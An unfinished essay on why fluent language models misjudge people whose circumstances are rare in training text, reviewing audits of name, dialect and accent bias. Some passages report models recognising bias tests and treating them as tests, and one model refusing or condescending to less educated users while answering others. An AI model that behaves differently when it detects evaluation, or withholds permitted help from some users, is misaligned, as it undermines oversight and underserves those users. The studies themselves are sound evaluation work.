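# Fluent language models and their reasoning errors about underrepresented people

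## What the problem is and why average scores miss it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on such models, about symptoms, leases, debts and much else. The answers nearly always read well, but in some of them the model interprets the message correctly and still draws the wrong conclusion about the person who wrote it, because circumstances like theirs seldom appear in the text the model learned from.

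In a constructed example, a woman with diabetes has lived in her car since the spring. Her doctor prescribes a month's supply of insulin, and that evening she asks a chatbot how to store it, mentioning the car. The reply is kind. It acknowledges that starting insulin can feel overwhelming, tells her to keep the unopened pens in the refrigerator and the current one at room temperature, suggests a phone reminder and wishes her well. This is correct as general advice about insulin, but she has no refrigerator for the unopened pens and no room in which to keep the current one.

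A useful reply would start with the car. The *EADSG Guidelines* on insulin therapy, from the East African Diabetes Study Group, give storage limits of 28 days at 30 °C and 45 days at 25 °C, so insulin can last for weeks without a refrigerator. Heat is the danger, and the guidelines list the glove box and closed, parked vehicles among the places to avoid, so the car matters more than the missing refrigerator. The reply should also address how much medicine the person carries. *Tackling Inequalities in Access to Medicines for People Experiencing Homelessness*, a review of interview studies, describes people who carry a month of medicine in a backpack and lose it or have it stolen. Its remedies include storage services and prescriptions for 7 days instead of 30, and a model could suggest both. This isn't specialist knowledge, since Wolters Kluwer's summary of the American Diabetes Association's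 2025 standards lists housing instability among the things clinicians should consider when they make treatment decisions.

Researchers in medical AI call this a contextual error: advice that is plausible in general but wrong for this person's situation.

### Surface form, circumstance and two opposite errors

The woman's message contains two kinds of information about her: surface form and circumstance. Surface form is how a person or message sounds or looks, such as names, accent, dialect, spelling and tone. A circumstance is a fact about someone's life that can affect the right answer, such as housing, legal status, income pattern, family structure or local services. The chatbot handled her surface form well, reading the message, matching her tone and answering politely, but it made a mistake about her circumstance.

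A model can ignore a circumstance that should change its answer, or it can make the opposite error and change its answer because of an irrelevant detail. Suppose the same woman asks what the abbreviation HbA1c on her lab report means (it is a measure of average blood sugar over recent months). Neither her housing nor her name affects the answer. The model makes the second error if it gives her a vaguer explanation than it gives a homeowner, or steers the conversation towards drug use. Fixing one error can easily worsen the other. A developer who trains a model to disregard everything personal will probably get fewer stereotyped replies, but more advice that assumes the user has a refrigerator.

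The detail can reach the model through an explicit or an implicit cue. An explicit cue states an identity or circumstance outright, such as "I live in my car". An implicit cue leaves the reader to infer it from a postal code, a first name, or a remark about showering at the gym and parking somewhere different each night. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of current models, uses both explicit cues and names. For Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, two small open models, the smallest effect the audit could detect was larger with names than with explicit cues on all three of its outcomes. At least in those tests, a finding of no difference is therefore weaker evidence for names than for explicit cues.

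Researchers separate the two errors with matched pairs. Each pair is two versions of one case that differ in a single detail about the person. In a should-change pair, the correct answer differs between the versions, as it does for the storage question when one woman has a kitchen and the other has a car. In a should-stay pair, the correct answer is the same in both versions, as it is for the HbA1c question with the same change of housing. A fixed list of relevant and irrelevant facts about people therefore won't work, because relevance depends on what the person asked.

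A test therefore also needs both should-stay and should-change pairs. A model that ignores everything about the user will pass every should-stay pair, while a model that reacts to everything will at least change its answer in the should-change pairs. Scoring takes some care, since a changed answer can still be wrong.

### Who is missing from the training text

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model receives a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model writes fluently. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further for its intended use. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in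 which people judge which replies they prefer and developers adjust the model to produce more replies like those.

Neither step requires anyone to try the advice. A rater with a refrigerator at home may well prefer the kind reply about refrigerators. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of research on rare information, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) add that the preference data is small and leans heavily towards common material, which can push a model towards generic answers.

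An underrepresented population is a group of people whose circumstances appear rarely in training text, or mostly as described by others. How often a group's circumstances appear depends partly on place and language. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that a model's training text is likely to contain far more about New York than about Nairobi.

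Such a group need not be small in the world. *A descriptive study of diabetes management practices among persons with diabetes* covers 137 patients in Tororo District, Uganda. Only 13.1% of them kept unopened insulin in a refrigerator, while 26.3% used clay pots and 19.0% a bathroom. The sample is modest and comes from one district, but the chatbot's reply would have suited roughly one in eight of these patients. Mentions of clay pots in the training text would not be enough either, because the *EADSG Guidelines* warn that improvised coolers, such as a pot of sand or a container of water, can contaminate insulin and cause abscesses at the injection site.

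Gaps in the data are harder to spot when a group is described by other people, because text about the group exists. *Diabetes care for people experiencing homelessness in the UK* reports a national survey of clinicians, homelessness staff and voluntary-sector workers, in which 57% rated diabetes outcomes for homeless people as poor or very poor. Their view is useful, but it is the view of people who provide services. A model that learns from many documents like this one will learn a lot about missed appointments and amputations, and much less about where someone living in a car keeps her insulin in July.

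### Command of language and the ability to reason with it

The useless reply is persuasive because listeners assume that a stranger who speaks in long, coherent sentences has knowledge and reasoning behind them, a habit that serves people well with each other. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) calls the general form of this inference the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy and divides linguistic ability in two to prevent it.

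Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's words and the rules for combining them, such as the rule that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" and not "is". Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning and keeping track of a situation as it unfolds. Good advice about insulin in a car requires two things that grammar doesn't supply: the knowledge that parked cars get hot, and a picture of this woman's day in which she has no kitchen to go back to.

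Mahowald and colleagues base the division on evidence from the human brain. Brain regions that respond to sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still play chess. The order in which language models acquire abilities during training provides a different kind of evidence. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the open model OLMo 2 through its training. The model scored above 80% on every grammatical phenomenon in a standard test within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on false-belief tasks, which require working out what a character wrongly believes. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that well-formed prose emerged between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no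 matching transition in tests of mathematics, world knowledge and common sense.

Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, object that the distinction between formal and functional competence needs justifying. They argue that even if adults use different brain mechanisms for language and thought, it does not follow that the two develop separately, and that syntax may itself limit which thoughts a person can express. Meaning is the hardest part to classify. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. The insulin case suggests that this split will not always be clean. When a model writes "keep it at room temperature" to someone who lives in her car, it seems fair to describe the error either as a failure to understand what the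 phrase means for her or as a gap in knowledge about cars.

Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied five models on ten tasks, half formal and half functional. For each task they located the circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. Formal circuits overlapped little with functional ones, but they also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single grammar module. A second measure supported the theory more, since circuits for formal tasks did other formal tasks better than they did functional ones.

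The essay *Large Language Models* (2023) holds that the distinction is useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain, and that seems right. For judging advice, it is enough to know that the prose can be good while the conclusion is bad, and that the prose is easier to check. *CLExEval* (2026) gives an example from medicine. Two small models diagnosed a blockage of the duodenum when the true diagnosis was a blockage at the stomach's outlet, and their reasoning was articulate and well organised. The study suggests that such confident presentation helps explain why automated graders, themselves language models, can give a wrong diagnosis a perfect score.

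Models' functional abilities have improved greatly since 2023, when Mahowald and colleagues cited GPT-4's trouble with large-number arithmetic. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), four current models solved all 52 of the standard engineering problems. A general inability to reason is therefore a poor explanation for bad insulin advice from the best models. But engineering problems don't test whether models apply their reasoning ability to a person whose life is unusual.

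### The arithmetic of averages

Nor do most overall scores. Suppose 2% of a model's users have some rare circumstance. The model is right 99% of the time for everyone else and 40% of the time for them. Its overall score is

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 40% = 97.02% + 0.80% = 97.82%

or 97.8%, which looks excellent. Now count people. Out of 10,000 users, the 9,800 without the circumstance get 98 wrong answers between them. The 200 who have it get 120. So 2% of the users receive 55% of the errors. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) uses a measure for this, the Disparity Ratio, which divides a group's share of the errors by its share of the data. A ratio of 1 would mean that errors fall in proportion; here it is about 27.5. That paper concerns Japanese verbs, not people, but it found the same pattern in real systems: about 98% accuracy overall, with the errors clustered in rare classes of verb.

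Average scores are even more misleading when comparing models. Suppose an update raises accuracy for the majority from 99% to 99.5% but lowers it for the rare group from 40% to 20%. The overall score rises to 97.91%, so a developer who watches only that score would ship the update. With these proportions, a gain of one percentage point for the majority offsets a loss of 49 points for the minority.

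Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They add that testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would greatly increase its measured accuracy. Outsiders can rarely check for such differences because, according to an analysis the paper cites, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues report their evaluation results in full.

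The calculation also makes the usual test look better than it is, because it assumes the test includes the rare group. A 500-question test that included the group in true proportion would have ten questions about them, and a score of four out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Many tests will have no questions about the group, and on those the model in the example would score 99%. Badhe and colleagues note that developers of standard benchmarks often draw their questions from human exams and Wikipedia-style trivia, where local and uncommon knowledge rarely appears.

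Running a benchmark again will not reveal a model's errors about people its questions leave out. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for question difficulty. If a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between a benchmark's questions, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs can reveal the improvement. The theorem is about difficulty, not populations, but the same reasoning applies because an average score includes only the questions that were asked.

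Errors can also cancel out in an average. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which examines language models that stand in for survey respondents, points out that a simulated sample can match the population's mean while being wrong about every subgroup in it. Similarly, a model that gives advice could be right on average while overestimating how much help some callers need and underestimating it for the rest.

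Breaking scores down by group can help, but the results need careful interpretation. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting the error for the worst-served group, with uncertainty intervals where groups are small, and testing that answers stay the same where groups do not actually differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that, even in simple settings, the best possible predictor can be expected to perform differently across groups. For example, patients without housing may have more complicated illnesses or less complete records, so a lower score for them would not by itself show that the model reasons badly about housing. A matched pair tests that reasoning more directly, because the illness, the drug and the wording stay the same and only the housing changes.

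## How well models handle names, accents and dialect

The chatbot in the insulin example handled its user's surface form well. How well real models do this depends on the feature and on what counts as handling it. A model might understand a message in dialect but still rate its writer as less employable, or it might treat the writer fairly but answer the question incorrectly. Results so far are best for names, which researchers also test most often.

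### Names

In the standard test for name bias in hiring, which is older than language models, researchers send employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the name, one more common among Black Americans and one among White Americans, and compare how many get a call back. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs each and asked for a yes or no answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. No later model significantly favoured White names. Some, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no reliable gap, and others favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points.

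Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but this does not prove there was no effect. Hiring ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 points, and the rankings in lending and triage were too noisy to rule out an effect as large as one found in an earlier study of charity appeals.

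The models could also recognize a fairness test. They ranked four candidates as tied every time when only the names differed, but they did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on groups that disguised the test by varying qualifications too. Only 2% of the models' explanations for these groups mentioned such a test. An audit that doesn't disguise its purpose may measure only how models behave when they recognize that they are being tested for bias.

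A model can also give fair yes-or-no answers about people while describing them unevenly. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. The facts stayed largely stable when the name changed, but the evaluative wording varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) put names into short biographies and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the person. All but one of the models called people with Black names self-disciplined less often, by an average of 6.0 percentage points across the 19. Yet all 19 rated them as more hireable, by an average of 3.1 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected hiring bias in particular because it is easy to audit, which would explain the pattern, but the study did not examine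 how the models were trained.

### Judgments of people who write in dialect

The evidence on dialect is much less reassuring. The best-known study is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), though the models it tested are now old. The researchers adapted an experiment in which people hear speakers of two dialects and judge their character. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, and translated each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities of possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

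The 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked African American English to words such as "dirty", "rude" and "ignorant", and to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These percentages do not predict real verdicts, since no court would decide a case on a tweet alone, but the gap between the dialects still needs explaining.

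Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether increasing model size or training on human feedback reduced the prejudice. Larger models predicted text in the dialect better, a sign that they understood it better, but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5's direct statements about African Americans more positive than GPT-3's, but had no clear effect on what the model associated with the dialect. The feedback itself may be part of the problem. Developers often fine-tune a language model using scores from a reward model, which predicts the replies people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting these preferences on African American English, and often scored such texts below their standard counterparts.

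Newer models show the same prejudice. Törnberg gave the 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, self-introductions and messages with the same content in both dialects. When the text was in African American English, the models were less likely to call its tone professional (by 77 percentage points) or its speaker educated (69), hireable (31) or intelligent (18). The largest gaps are the easiest to dispute, because many readers would call any informal text less professional, and because the study applied a list of dialect features systematically, so its examples may be denser in dialect than ordinary writing. The drop in hireability is harder to defend, because the same models had rated people as slightly more hireable when a name signalled that they were Black.

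Other tests find smaller effects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked how ten open models would describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate, and added two Nigerian varieties of English. For each adjective they computed

q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English)

where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. For negative adjectives about tenants, Nigerian Pidgin had an average q of 0.181. Since e^0.181 is about 1.20, such words were roughly 20% more probable. But q was only modestly larger than the differences that arose when the researchers swapped trivial facts, such as liking red and liking blue.

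Some of the penalty may reflect models' unfamiliarity with a dialect. For a roommate who wrote in Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. Abdullah and Orji also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. It averaged 195 for Pidgin and 71 for standard American English. Nigerian Standard English had the lowest perplexity, 46, and models linked it to negative words less than they linked standard American English to them. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because African American English had the highest perplexity and models still linked it to a fairly coherent set of insults, including "shady" and "irresponsible". A language model wrote the Nigerian texts, so they may differ from what Nigerians write.

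The format of the test also affects how much bias it finds. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings grew when the models received both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran had found no such effect for names, so their result would have been a poor predictor of this one.

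### Understanding a dialect and reasoning in it

Maths and logic questions have correct answers, unlike most judgments of character, so they can be used to test how well a model handles a dialect. If it handles the dialect well, translating the questions into that dialect should not change its accuracy.

Models are often slightly less accurate when questions are written in dialect. *EnDive*, a 2025 benchmark of reasoning questions in several dialects, reports that GPT-4o scored 91.75% on yes-or-no reading questions in standard English and 88.33% in African American English. But GPT-4o-mini scored higher on one set of maths problems in Indian English (92.07%) than in standard English (88.94%). *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that models also wrote simpler chains of reasoning for questions in African American English, and that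 the disparities were largest in the social sciences and humanities.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) gives larger figures, with drops of 7 to 20 percentage points on a broad multiple-choice exam. These figures cover only questions that a model had already answered correctly in standard English, which exaggerates the effect. For example, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 70%. If it then repeated only the questions it got right, guessing afresh where it didn't know the answer, it would get about 62.5 out of every 70 right, or 89%, an 11-point drop without any change in dialect. The study also found lower average accuracy across all the questions, so this selection doesn't explain the whole effect.

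The gap persists in much newer models. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced ReDial, a set of matched reasoning questions in standard and African American English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) used it to test three families of open models and two versions of GPT-5.5 on maths, algorithms, logic and planning. Every family did worse in African American English.

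A model could lose accuracy by misreading a question or by reading it correctly and then reasoning less well. *The Dialect Tax* tested one possible cause of misreading, which is that unfamiliar spellings may break into awkward tokens. Forcing models to read one character at a time should remove that problem, but the accuracy gap widened in five of nine models and narrowed in four. The study also found that a simple classifier could identify a question's dialect from a model's internal activity as it answered. Information about the dialect therefore persists until the model answers, though it need not influence what the model writes.

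More reasoning may help models recognize dialects. In *DialectLLM* (2026), models that wrote out their reasoning were consistently better at identifying dialects and completing replies in them. A more direct way to separate the two explanations would be to have a model restate each question in standard English before answering, then score the restatement and the answer separately.

### Accents

Speech adds another source of error. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025) reviews earlier work on transcription, which found substantial differences in error rates between native and non-native speakers of English. Newer speech models process the audio directly, so an accent can affect the reply even when the model recognizes every word.

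In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played 12 such models recordings of 406 non-native speakers reading the same paragraph. They scored how much the replies differed across six native languages, from 0 (every group gets the same mix of suggestions) to 100 (the groups' suggestions do not overlap). The average score was 12.3 when models suggested hobbies and 2.3 when they reviewed the speaker as a job candidate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 22.5 on hobbies and 0 on candidate reviews, so a test of hiring alone would have missed the difference. Chance produces some variation, and one model's hobby score of 16.4 was not statistically significant. How much harm a different hobby suggestion does is debatable.

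*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the quality of advice that models gave to speakers with different accents. Replies tied on respectfulness in 88% of head-to-head comparisons but differed in helpfulness. Replies to speakers with Eastern European accents won 31.6% of comparisons, the lowest rate of any accent. On a five-point scale, the gap between the best- and worst-served accents was 0.59 for LFM2-Audio and 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni, the strongest model in the test.

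A language model did the grading there, but *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Klejch, 2026) used measures that need no automated judge and also found differences between combinations of accent and gender, in how closely replies fitted the prompt and how long they were. By contrast, *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models answering spoken multiple-choice questions were relatively robust to demographic factors and much more sensitive to the language and the order of the options. However, the study classes accent as a linguistic factor, not a demographic one, so its finding of robustness applies most clearly to gender.

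### Users presented as less educated or less fluent

Sometimes a model is told directly about a user's education or English proficiency. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and scored the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all long superseded. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. On 1,000 science questions, Claude's accuracy dropped most clearly, while GPT-4's slight drop for less educated users was not significant.

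Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such increase. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users. Some refusals said the topic seemed outside the user's life experience, though Claude answered the same question correctly for others.

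These results are more about how models respond to a description of the user than to the user's language. The questions were in standard English, so the results do not show how a model treats someone whose own writing contains mistakes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked whether the penalty remains when a user sounds like a member of a group without naming it. They had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete sentences from Wikipedia. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals. Writing the instruction in African American or Singaporean English cut refusals to almost zero. The completions were slightly closer to the original text than with standard English, but also more negative, especially on politics and religion. This is limited evidence against the idea that dialect always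 brings worse service, because only the instruction was in dialect and resemblance to Wikipedia is a rough measure of quality.

### Whether different cues measure the same thing

A test that uses only one cue may mislead if stating an identity and implying it can have opposite effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*. They combined parts of 501 questions about health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, into 14,440 prompts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. Each had to answer yes or no, or give a single number for questions about salaries.

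The researchers signalled race in four ways:

- a first name, in a note that looked like the chatbot's memory of the user
- a translation of the question into African American English
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- a statement such as "User is a Black male"

For each cue, the researchers took the average answer to each prompt with the cue and subtracted the average answer without it. This gave every cue a list of shifts, one per prompt, and they calculated how closely the lists correlated.

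Psychologists use two checks for this kind of measurement. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree. If a Black name and African American English both convey that the user is Black, they should shift the same answers in similar ways. Discriminant validity means that measures of different things give different results. If a model responds to race, Black and White names should produce different patterns of shifts.

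| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names for the same group, from different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and stated identity, same group | 0.84 |
| Chat history and other cues, same group | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same group | 0.49 |
| Black and White names | 0.99 |
| Stated Black and stated White identity | 0.89 |

The kind of cue mattered more than the user's group. Overall, shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while shifts within the same group correlated at only 0.66 when the kind of cue differed. Someone who knew how a Black name changed the answers could predict the effect of a White name almost perfectly, but would learn much less about the effect of dialect.

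A high correlation does not prove equal treatment, because it would not change if a model suggested $2,000 less to every user with a Black name. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. These were close to equal for names, but dialect and stated identity often produced gaps. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users on the same questions.

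One reason may be that names give a model little information about race. When the researchers asked Llama to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.4% of the time from a stated identity, 14.8% from dialect and about 5% to 12% from names. Cues also introduce features unrelated to race. The earlier conversations raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, and reading level affected the answers independently of race.

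The study measures whether changing a name changes the model's answer, not whether the answer is correct. A physician had limited the health questions to symptoms for which the right advice does not depend on demographics, so if a different name changes the answer from yes to no, one of the two answers is wrong. The study does not detect errors when the model gives the same wrong answer for both names.

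### From names to circumstances

On this evidence, recent models handle names well in simple decisions, but less evenly in descriptions. They can usually interpret dialect, but they reason somewhat less accurately in it and often judge people who use it more harshly. Results for accents vary by model and task, and most of the models tested were small.

A model can pass a name audit perfectly and still make errors about people's circumstances. Suppose researchers call the woman with the insulin Emily in one version and Lakisha in the other, and the chatbot recommends the refrigerator both times. The model passes because a name should not affect how anyone stores insulin, but the woman has no refrigerator in either version. A name audit cannot catch this error because it consists entirely of should-stay pairs, in which the answer should be the same for both versions.

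Name bias and errors about people's circumstances need different remedies. Developers can reduce name bias by training a model to give the same answer whatever the name. To account for a person's circumstances, a model has to change the right answers in the right way. In Törnberg's test, 18 of 19 models were more likely to describe a person as poor if the name was Hispanic, by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Training could remove this tendency without teaching a model how to advise someone who says they can't afford their medicine.

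## Why circumstances that are rare in training text lead to wrong inferences

People rarely describe their whole situation when they ask a question. Someone who asks how to store insulin seldom mentions that she owns a refrigerator, and most storage advice is written for people who have one. A model has to fill in what the message leaves out, and it tends to assume whatever was common in its training text.

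### A weighted sum over possible circumstances

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and multiplying the probabilities of those tokens gives the probability of the whole reply y to a message x. If the message doesn't say which circumstance c the writer is in, that probability is a weighted sum over the possibilities:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,c) p(c|x)

Here p(c|x) is the probability that the writer is in circumstance c, given message x, and p(y|x,c) is the probability of reply y if the writer is in that circumstance. The model need not calculate the sum explicitly. The formula separates two mistakes that can produce the same bad reply. The model can give a rare circumstance too little weight, or it can predict poorly what follows from it.

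To see the first mistake, suppose the woman with the insulin doesn't say that she lives in her car, but mentions showering at the gym and parking somewhere different each night. Suppose people without a home are 100 times as likely to write this as people with one. If 1 in 50 of the people who ask about insulin has no home, the remark raises the probability that she has none to 67%. If the training text makes it look like 1 in 1,000, the same remark raises it to only 9%. Now let the model give advice that works without a refrigerator 90% of the time to someone without a home, and 2% of the time to someone with one. The two weights lead to very different chances of useful advice:

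0.67 × 90% + 0.33 × 2% = 61%

0.09 × 90% + 0.91 × 2% = 10%

The model has the right advice in both cases, but with the lower weight it gives that advice only one time in ten.

For the second mistake, suppose she writes "I live in my car". The weight on that circumstance is now 1, and the sum has a single term. If the model learned little about insulin in cars, it might give safe advice 30% of the time and otherwise suggest keeping the insulin in the glove box or something equally bad. Her chance of safe advice is 1 × 30% = 30%, and more hints about her housing won't improve it. A simple check is to state the circumstance outright and ask again. If the error disappears, the weight was probably the problem. The check isn't perfect, because a model can infer a relevant fact correctly, such as the user's country, and still not use it.

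Knowing exactly how common each circumstance is would not be enough to prevent these errors. If 98% of the people who send a certain message own a refrigerator, a model that always picks the most probable reply will give all of them advice that assumes they have one. It would do better to ask, or to add a sentence for people without a refrigerator, since this gives the majority very little extra to read.

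### Rare facts

The clearest evidence that rarity causes errors comes from trivia questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

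To check whether questions about rare things are just harder, the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions for which many documents had been removed, which is good evidence that the missing documents caused the drop.

They also compared five large collections of text and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others, so more web text of the same kind would do little to help a model learn them. They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well.

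That forecast now looks too gloomy, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts and separated storage from recall. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the rest. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band played its first gig, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but often failed to recall them. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where rarity still matters:

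| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-read fifth of pages | Least-read fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 pp |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 pp |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 pp |

A model may therefore seem not to know what follows from a circumstance for two reasons. It may never have learned that insulin spoils in a parked car, or it may be able to complete that sentence in a leaflet but fail to give the warning when someone asks how to store insulin. For the best models, the second reason now seems more likely with any fact that has a Wikipedia page. But even the rarest facts in this test had one. The opening hours of a shelter's medicine lockers probably don't, and models may still not have learned facts like that.

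### Small changes to familiar problems

A rare circumstance often turns a common question into a slightly different one, and models can miss the difference even when they have the knowledge they need. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about how to get somewhere nearby, such as a car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but here the car has to come too. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type. The paper attributes this to a failure to activate knowledge the models already have. That is plausible, since the models can state that a car wash needs a car, but the cause is inferred from the wrong answers and was not observed directly.

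Models sometimes make these errors even when the prompt states the unusual condition. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tested models on slightly altered versions of well-known mathematics problems and puzzles. OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen3-32B often gave the solution to the familiar version, ignoring or rewriting conditions in the question. A chatbot makes a similar error when it recommends a refrigerator to a woman who has just mentioned living in her car.

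In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version of the problem and almost never on another, although only the numbers differed. The models did well when asked instead how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer. This rules out trouble with reading the numbers, understanding families or adding one as the cause of the errors.

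After training on examples of the puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect scores on most versions, but it still did badly on a very similar puzzle that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Training a model on examples about insulin kept in cars may therefore not improve its answers for someone who lives in a tent.

These results apply to rare circumstances only by analogy. Nezhurina and colleagues didn't measure whether the harder versions were rarer in training text, and they acknowledge that their problems lack variety. Most of the models are old, and even among them, the performance of o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly between versions of a problem. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led people and models to make similar mistakes. People who got a question wrong were much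 more likely to get it wrong again, so inattention doesn't explain all their errors.

The newest models rarely fail on easy questions, but their failures are still unpredictable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) grouped 544 simple prompts into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Images were involved in 73% of the remaining errors, so the weakness in text is smaller than that gap suggests.

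### Answers in an unfamiliar unit

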